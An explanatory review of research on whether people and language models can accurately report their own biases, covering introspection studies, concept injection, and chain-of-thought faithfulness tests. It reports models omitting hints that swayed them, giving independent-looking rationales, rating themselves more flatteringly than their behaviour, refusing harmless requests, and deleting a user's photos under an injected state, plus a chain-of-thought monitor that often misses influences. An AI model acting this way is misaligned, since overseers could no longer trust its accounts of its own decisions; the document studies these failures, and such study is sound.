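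Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the blind spot. As Mandel and colleagues summarise it, West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots. This might have been justified if they really were less biased, but they generally did no better on tests of the biases themselves. Mandel and colleagues used an ability test instead of self-reported exam scores and found that ability correlated 0.20 with the size of the blind spot in both of their experiments. This correlation is weak, and a 2015 study of other biases had not found it.

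Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, asked 1,014 people to predict reactions to everyday situations, using scenarios that did not describe a bias. In one, a professor evaluates a job candidate she likes who has an average publication record. Half the participants imagined being the professor, and half predicted what a professor named Nancy would do. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers mean that prior opinions colour the reaction, the average prediction was 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for oneself.

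In a second study, 1,004 people predicted choices, such as between two recommended neurologists, Tom and Emily. They expected others to favour the man more than they would themselves. The researchers found similar gaps for age, race and class, and the gap was wider among people who believed more strongly that such biases are common.

The gap disappeared in a third study, when people made predictions for themselves and someone else side by side. This was mostly because they expected less bias from the other person, rather than more from themselves. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from overestimating other people's bias. Wang and Jeon never observed what anyone chose, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from this and how much comes from people underestimating their own bias.

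### Evidence that people can report how they choose

The best evidence that people can accurately report what influences their choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated by fitting statistical models to each person's choices.

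When people chose between homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one version of the study and 0.86 in another. About half of these people had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when they were excluded. When people chose between real films, the average correlation was 0.57. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

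This method has a big advantage over the experiment with the job applicant because the researchers could compare what each participant said with what that participant did, instead of comparing group averages. Each participant made 100 choices, and the attributes changed from one choice to the next, so the choices come close to a set of reruns for one person.

Morris and colleagues also repeated the test with observers. To make the comparison harder for the participants, they showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer a bonus for describing them accurately. The participants received no such bonus, but their correlations were still higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They seem to have known something that observers could not infer from their choices. This knowledge may have come from introspection, though Morris and colleagues concede that people could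 also have drawn on memories of earlier choices or theories about their own tastes. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against these alternatives.

Participants described their method less accurately. They reported whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as basing the decision on a single attribute. Between 35 and 47 per cent got all three right, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

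These results are compatible with the stocking experiment, which tested a different kind of influence. A person who weighs size heavily when choosing a home usually intends to. The accuracy scores do not cover unintended influences, such as the order in which the two homes appeared, which the researchers shuffled. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may be less accurate about social biases, which they may not want to notice or admit.

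*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings for sheerness without knowing why the last pair seemed sheerest. This distinction may defend introspection, but it doesn't defend bias reports, because they are claims about causes.

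### What makes a report more accurate

How accurately people report a bias probably depends most on the kind of influence. Nisbett and Wilson found some agreement between the weights that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they gave to different factors and the weights they actually gave. Both professions learn explicit rules about what should count, so their members can give a fairly accurate answer by reciting the rules. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be worst at noticing the effects of order, position, contrast with whatever came just before, tone of voice, and things that didn't happen.

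This is bad news for bias reports, because the rules exclude the influence in question, and reciting them will never reveal it.

Asking people about a specific cue gets more of them to say it influenced them, but their answers aren't necessarily more accurate. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for another, 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably influenced.

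A classic experiment by Norman Maier shows the same problem. His subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum, and many thought of it soon after Maier casually set a cord moving. When asked how they got the idea, just under a third mentioned this hint. Maier had first shown some subjects a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

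A fairer question would include several cues, some of them decoys, so that saying yes to everything gives no advantage. Morris and colleagues did something similar when they asked people how much weight they had given each of nine attributes, many of which a given person had ignored.

*Prompt questions* help because people forget both the cue and their earlier opinion. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students gave their views on busing children to integrate schools, and a week or two later discussed it with a persuasive student working for the experimenters. Most of those who had favoured busing changed sides. They then recalled, on average, having been against it all along, even though the researchers had warned that they would check. People who don't know their opinion has changed can hardly report what changed it. But asking promptly is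 not enough, since the shoppers were wrong about the stockings within moments of choosing.

Embarrassment about a bias is harder to separate from ignorance of it. When Pronin and colleagues surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, people said they were less prone than other travellers to biases that reflect badly on a person, but not to more respectable ones. They also said they were less prone to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, and about equally prone to those that are easy to notice. The embarrassing biases were mostly the hard-to-notice ones, so the survey can't show how much each factor contributes. Procrastination was an exception, being unflattering but easy to notice, and people were quite willing to admit to it.

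Making it easier for people to admit bias does not by itself make their admissions accurate. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) found that an hour of training made employees more willing to say that their biases matched the general population's, but its effects on behaviour were mostly null. Some employees may have learned something about themselves, while others may have just given the answer they thought the trainers wanted.

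### A report about a decision that cannot be repeated

Most of these experiments show that a group's explanations were wrong, but not that any particular person's was. If learning "ocean-moon" raised the share of students who named Tide from 10 to 20 per cent, and put nobody off it, about half of those who named it would have done so anyway. For that half, "My mother uses Tide" could have been the full explanation, and the experimenters could not tell which students these were.

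How much a person's report should change our minds depends on how often people say the same thing when it is false. Suppose a manager's remark affects human recruiters as it affected the model in the example of the 100 applications, where it caused 14 of the 62 acceptances. Before a recruiter says anything, the chance that the remark caused a given acceptance is 23 per cent. If recruiters admit to being swayed in 55 per cent of cases whether or not they were, as people might with a plausible cause like the power saw, an admission doesn't change that chance.

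Suppose instead that recruiters are fairly perceptive, and admit to being swayed in 60 per cent of the cases where they were and 20 per cent of the cases where they weren't. If a recruiter admits to being swayed, the chance that they were rises to 47 per cent. If they deny it, the chance falls to 13 per cent. So even a sincere and well-informed admission can be more likely wrong than right when the bias changes few decisions.

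Those rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from the person concerned. In the study of homes and films, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues found no questionnaire or test that reliably predicted it. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest, so a recruiter's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Someone who accurately reports their biases when choosing homes may also not do so when judging people.

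The facts surrounding a decision are usually easier to establish than its cause. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know things about their own attention, intentions and history that an observer does not. If a recruiter decided before opening a manager's note, the note can't have caused the decision. If the recruiter says "I never noticed the note", that is weaker evidence that it had no effect. In one experiment they describe, people listened to a voice in one ear while tones played in the other. They could not later tell those tones from new ones, but they liked the tones they had heard before better than the new ones.

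The doctor at the walk-in clinic could likewise say whether the patient suggested a laxative before or after the examination, and whether a spinal problem had come to mind. These details make some explanations more likely and rule out others, but whether the suggestion changed the treatment must still be inferred.

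## Whether language models can detect their own states and tendencies

Researchers can test a language model's self-reports more thoroughly than a person's, because they can rerun the model's decisions and alter its internal states. They have tested whether models know their general tendencies, as in "I often give in when a user pushes back", and whether they can detect a current state, as in "something is making me think about bread". A model could have either ability without the other, and a good bias report might need both.

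### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model knows things about its own behaviour that another model cannot learn by studying that behaviour. They asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. One question asked for the second character of the model's response if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". Other questions asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

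Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on its own answers to such questions, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the result. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

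In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. GPT-4o's self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had only memorised a description of itself, its predictions would have continued to match its old behaviour.

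Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models could not predict the length of a long response or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't work out a whole review before producing its first token.

The advantage also disappeared in the test closest to a bias report, which was to predict whether Llama would change its answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama, trained on its own record, predicted this with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same record, reached 76.5 per cent. Llama had learned something true about its tendency to give in, but GPT-4o could learn it equally well from the same evidence.

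A model could predict its own behaviour best without any self-knowledge. It is more similar to itself than to any other model, so if it answers from a general sense of what models like it would do, its answers will fit its own behaviour best. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence it assigned the higher probability. Then they asked it which sentence was better English.

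Asking a model which sentence was grammatical and comparing the probabilities it gave each sentence both usually picked the right one, but the two methods agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's stated judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model, and the same was true when the task was to choose the likelier next word. The study doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because these models had no training in self-prediction and judging grammar is a different task from predicting behaviour. It does show that the fairest comparison is with a near-identical model, and GPT-4o is not that similar to Llama.

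Similarly, *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a different model given the same prompt and text can infer the sampling temperature as accurately as the model that wrote the text.

A more favourable result comes from Introspect-Bench, a set of four tests by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. Models had to do the following without special training:

- Predict a particular word, up to the tenth, of their own response.
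- Predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it.
- Work out which of five versions of a question had produced one of their responses.
- Write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of themselves to guess.

Models did better on tests about themselves than other models did, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But the comparison did not control for similarity, and the other models had not studied the target's behaviour, whereas those in Binder and colleagues' test had. In the dilemma test, which is the most interesting for bias, GPT-5.2's instant predictions of its eventual choice were closer to what it chose after reasoning than its instant answers to the dilemma were. The clue test provides little evidence because nearly every model scored above 90 per cent.

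### Habits that came from training

A model's biases are habits it picked up in training, usually without anyone describing them to it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues deliberately trained such habits into models. According to Song, Mahowald and Hu's summary of the work, models trained to write insecure code could then describe the habit with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Betley's team found the same with models trained to make risky decisions, and had not trained either group of models to describe themselves.

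A model can develop a habit long before it can report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen3 to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had random, hidden preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price, and the model saw only which option the character picked. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight the character gave to each attribute. They compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes.

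Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report its weights. The preferences were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense. Smaller versions of Qwen3 learned to choose about as well but did not learn to describe the new preferences accurately.

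So two models can make almost the same choices while only one can accurately report what it is weighing. Atkinson and colleagues also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting, in 32 pairs of such models. These parts overlapped more in the accurate reporters (a similarity of 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). This is some evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices.

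Developers might also directly train models to report their own tendencies. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes giving many copies of a model one known habit each, then training a single add-on that makes every copy state its own habit. The test is whether the add-on also works on copies it was not trained on.

### Self-descriptions and actual behaviour

Most people who want to know about a model's tendencies ask it. To check whether this works, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times each. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality tests, which might not suit language models. This questionnaire instead covered things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers were consistent and fell into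 five traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' responses to ordinary prompts on the same traits.

The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the low average, because it would still have allowed correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. The correlation was −0.14 for guardedness, the trait with the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

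Contreras also had three language models rate the responses. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts and engages, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Someone who checked the self-descriptions only against the models' ratings would have found them fairly convincing.

The study is limited because it compares models with one another. Two models might each predict their refusal rates accurately but use different thresholds for "often", which would lower the correlation. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) avoided this problem by asking each model for rates and checking whether it predicted higher rates in the situations where its measured rate was higher. Its sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in different academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B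 predicted a rate of 0 per cent for every subject.

They ran nine such tests, including one of demographic bias, on nine models from six companies. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
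| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test items improved the model's answers, but being asked about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. On demographic bias, both kinds of answers scored 0.26. This was one of the tests on which models differed most, so each model had distinctive tendencies it could have known about and apparently didn't. The frontier models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

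Models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. For harmful behaviours, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. This looks a lot like the bias blind spot in people, and the models' self-reports were too low when compared with their measured behaviour.

Giving models records of their own behaviour did not restore their advantage over outside observers in predicting it. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their measured behaviour in other situations, the models' predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states "mixed". The evidence is mostly negative for the tendencies that matter most to bias.

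### Concept injection

To test whether a model can detect its current state, researchers need to know what that state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey's study of Claude models, solved this problem by inducing a known state, using a method called *concept injection*.

1. Record the model's activations as it is about to answer "Tell me about bread". Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that represents bread.
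2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations at one *layer*, meaning one of the successive stages through which a model processes each token. Keep adding it while the model reads the question and writes its reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Compare the answers with those from control trials, in which nothing is injected.

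A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought that wasn't there. Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model say yes more often, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

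These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and a model detects 20 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm. A "yes" is always right, but a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent. In one trial, Opus 4.1 said that it detected no injected thought even though the concept "ocean" had been injected, and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

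The model also did much worse without the explanation in step 2. When Lindsey asked just whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. People who want a bias report usually ask without such an explanation, because they don't know which cue to warn the model about.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if the researchers had also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared. It was apparently checking its earlier activations, not just rereading the text. Its claim to have intended the word was still false, because the researchers had supplied both the word and the evidence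 that the model meant it.

### Noticing that something is unusual

Detecting an injection and identifying what was injected are fairly separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials, though there were only 80 in total.

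Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of those answers were "apple". If it had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to the right answer, but they were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may know that something has happened in their minds but make up the details.

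The control questions also weaken the case for detection. Under injection, Qwen sometimes agreed that it felt as though it had hands (29 per cent of the time at one setting) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16 per cent). At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At some layers and strengths, it reported its own injection clearly more often than it agreed with any of these controls, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

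Singh and colleagues found that three models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to their input. Alongside trials with injected thoughts, they ran trials that left the activations alone but used strange prompts, with instructions such as "You are obsessed with X." When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought in response to these prompts. This error may be excusable, since neither choice was right. But when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third choice, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly reported that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely noticed either kind of interference.

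The Claude models in Lindsey's study might have performed better, but outside researchers cannot alter their activations to test this. The finding still matters for bias reports, because a model that cannot distinguish a strange prompt from a strange internal state is unlikely to report reliably whether its opinion came from the evidence or from its own processing.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They kept the text the same, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, and asked the model to name the position or say "none". Three open models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. When the researchers put the concept's name in the text instead of injecting it, the models seldom picked out its position, so they were not just responding to an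 odd word.

The scores are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues tested each model only on concepts it had located well in earlier trials. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, also named a position in 37 per cent of the trials in which nothing had changed. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Singh and colleagues require a separate second-order process, so more detection experiments won't persuade them of this.

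Detecting an injection may also be an unusually easy task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights. An injection leaves a signal that is easy to detect, so a model that learns to detect it may have no access to anything subtler.

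### Why models say no

A model might detect an injection internally and still deny it. Lederman and Mahowald found that in injection trials where the models answered "no", the odds of a "yes" partway through the network were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed this increase.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how this works in Gemma 3 27B. Some components in the later layers act as gates that push the model towards "No" by default. Components in earlier layers respond to an injection, each to different kinds of change, and together they turn the gates down. If the gates go down far enough, the model can say yes. When the researchers reset the gates to their no-injection levels, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

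The default "No" comes from the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell trials with a thought from trials without one first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

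Assistants also learn to refuse certain requests, which seems to make them too ready to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training one small addition to the network raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. A model's denial is therefore partly a learned way of responding, which developers can change without giving the model any new information about itself. Singh and colleagues accept that the circuit exists but point out that it could be an ordinary anomaly detector.

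### States that change decisions without being reported

The most important question for bias is whether models report the states that affect their decisions. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested this with a vector linked to pain, which earlier researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Ferrara added the vector to three open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what, if anything, had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

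The largest of them, Qwen2.5-32B, never reported pain in 2,880 trials with an injection. The smaller models almost never reported pain more often with an injection than after reading their own altered answers without one, so the state itself added almost nothing to their reports. Keeping the vector active while the model answered the question made little difference.

The state still affected the model's behaviour. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with the pain vector injected, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with a sadness vector. A probe could also tell the two states apart almost perfectly from the activations just before the model reported. After some training with known injections, the two smaller models could report the state on every new task.

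Whether the vector represents pain is disputed, and the models may have had no state that the word fits. That can't fully explain their reports, because they could also have reported a change without calling it pain. In all 17,640 of its main reports, the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed. The models are fairly small and old, and a larger one might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a state can change what a model does, and be easy for an outsider to find with a probe, without appearing in the model's own report.

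A model may also mistake an internal influence for evidence. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports injecting concepts into models that take both images and text. When the image was plain grey, the models correctly reported the injected thought in about 35 per cent of trials. Real photographs interfered with these reports. When the researchers blanked out a photograph only in the later layers, after the model had processed it, correct reports stayed below 3 per cent, and in around 70 per cent of trials the model said the injected concept was visible in the picture. A recruiter makes the same kind of mistake when they like a candidate for a bad reason and then find the résumé impressive.

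### From an injected concept to a biased answer

An injected concept is out of place because nothing in the text accounts for it. A manager's remark on a job application is part of the text, and the model processes it the same way it processes the candidate's qualifications, so there may be no anomaly to detect even when the remark changes the decision. Success at detecting injected concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice an ordinary bias.

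A model that noticed the remark could still be wrong about whether the remark had swayed it. In the example of the 100 job applications, a model that reported being swayed every time it noticed the remark would be right only 16 per cent of the time. To do better, it would need to know what it would have decided without the remark. That is a question about a hypothetical prompt, so it is closer to Binder and colleagues' self-prediction test than to concept injection.

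On that test, trained models predicted quite well whether they would give in to "Are you sure?", with an accuracy of 74.5 per cent. If the screening model could tell changed decisions from unchanged ones with the same accuracy, it would correctly flag about 12 of the 16 decisions that the remark changed. It would also flag about 21 of the 84 that the remark did not change, so roughly two in three of its flags would be wrong.

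## What models leave out when they explain a decision

The simplest way to test a bias report is to add a cue, find the cases where the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. In the example of the 100 job applications, the manager's remark changed 16 decisions. If the model's explanations mentioned the remark in 4 of those cases, they left out an influence on the decision in the other 12.

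Many cue tests don't score cases like the 84 unchanged decisions, so a model could pass by citing the remark every time. A full test therefore records how often the model cites a cue that changed its answer and how often it cites one that did not.

### Hints in exam questions

Researchers have mostly put their cues in exam questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts for hard reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the correct answer in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. These features shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned them.

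In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers used six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

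Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models least often acknowledged hints about consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 per cent).

These rates depend partly on how a study decides whether a chain has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, agreement between the methods was sometimes barely better than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come from differences in how they counted acknowledgments.

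Many everyday cues are passing details, less conspicuous than exam hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added remarks, such as one about an airline's labour practices. When a remark changed the choice, another model read the chain of thought to check whether the remark had played a part. This second model was told which remark to look for, but detected the influence in only 16 per cent of cases. For the three Claude models, it could read only a summary of the chain of thought, which may have left out some mentions of the remark.

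The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with health questions in which the patient states an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale", and the opinion's influence was harder to detect there than in the chains of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. Which model seems more open therefore depends on whether one reads only the chains or only the final answers.

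### Agreeing with a suggestion and depending on it

If a user suggests an answer and the model gives the same one, the suggestion may have swayed the model, or the model may have known the answer already. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, separated these cases by asking each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer again in at most one rerun, and as non-influential if it did so in at least three. They dropped cases with exactly two. They told the models to end each response with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none".

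Nine of the eleven frontier models acknowledged a suggestion's influence in only 1 to 31 per cent of the cases where it had affected their decision. The other two did so more often, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference.

| Model | Credits an influential suggestion | Credits a non-influential suggestion | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
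| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of how often the model credits a suggestion that mattered and how often it leaves out one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.50, and so does always giving the same answer. None of the eleven models scored above 0.66. A test using only influential suggestions would have ranked GPT-5 mini first, even though its balanced accuracy was little better than guessing.

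A simple rule can beat these scores without any self-knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that attributing an answer to the suggestion whenever the two matched gave a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion has swayed them. But users can already see whether an answer matches their suggestion. They need the model's report for the cases where the two match, and there the rule is no better than chance.

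### Searching for biases nobody has named

All these tests start with a cue that someone thought to try. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study by Arcuschin and colleagues that found the effects of religion and Spanish, automates the search for *unverbalised biases*, which are attributes that change a model's decisions but that the model seldom cites as reasons in its chain of thought.

1. Sort the applications into ten groups of similar ones and take three from each group. Show these 30 to a language model and ask which attributes might affect the decision. This model never sees the decisions, so it can't pick attributes to fit them.
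2. Have the model write instructions for adding and removing each attribute, and use them to make two versions of each application. Another model discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways as well. It removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
3. Drop any attribute that the tested model already cites as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary decisions.
4. Run both versions of 20 applications from each group, then double the number at each stage. Use McNemar's test to compare the changes in each direction. Repeated testing gives chance more opportunities to produce a striking result, so the significance threshold is much stricter in the early stages.
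5. Look at the pairs in which the decision changed. If the model cites the attribute as a reason in more than 30 per cent of them, drop it.

The researchers ran this on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The effects in the table are percentage-point differences in acceptance rate.

| Task | Applicants the models favoured | Models affected | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
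| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with stronger Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | People with a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
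| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The system found the biases involving Spanish, English proficiency and formal writing without being told to look for them. An earlier study of gender and race bias had used the same résumés with hand-picked cues, but had not covered Spanish. A follow-up test suggested that Spanish affected QwQ-32B's decisions partly as a sign of ethnicity or culture, not only as a language skill. The three biases did not appear consistently across the tasks, so an employer couldn't safely assume that a model tested on loans would treat job applicants the same way.

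To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise particular attributes. The method found 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly excluded all 40 it was told to state openly. The individual results are less certain than this suggests, because about a third of the reported effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero.

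The method also counts an attribute as verbalised when a model mentions it only to dismiss it. This matters most for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In some loan decisions, Grok called demographic details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details did affect the decision, this statement is a false denial, which is a worse bias report than silence, but the procedure would leave the bias off its list.

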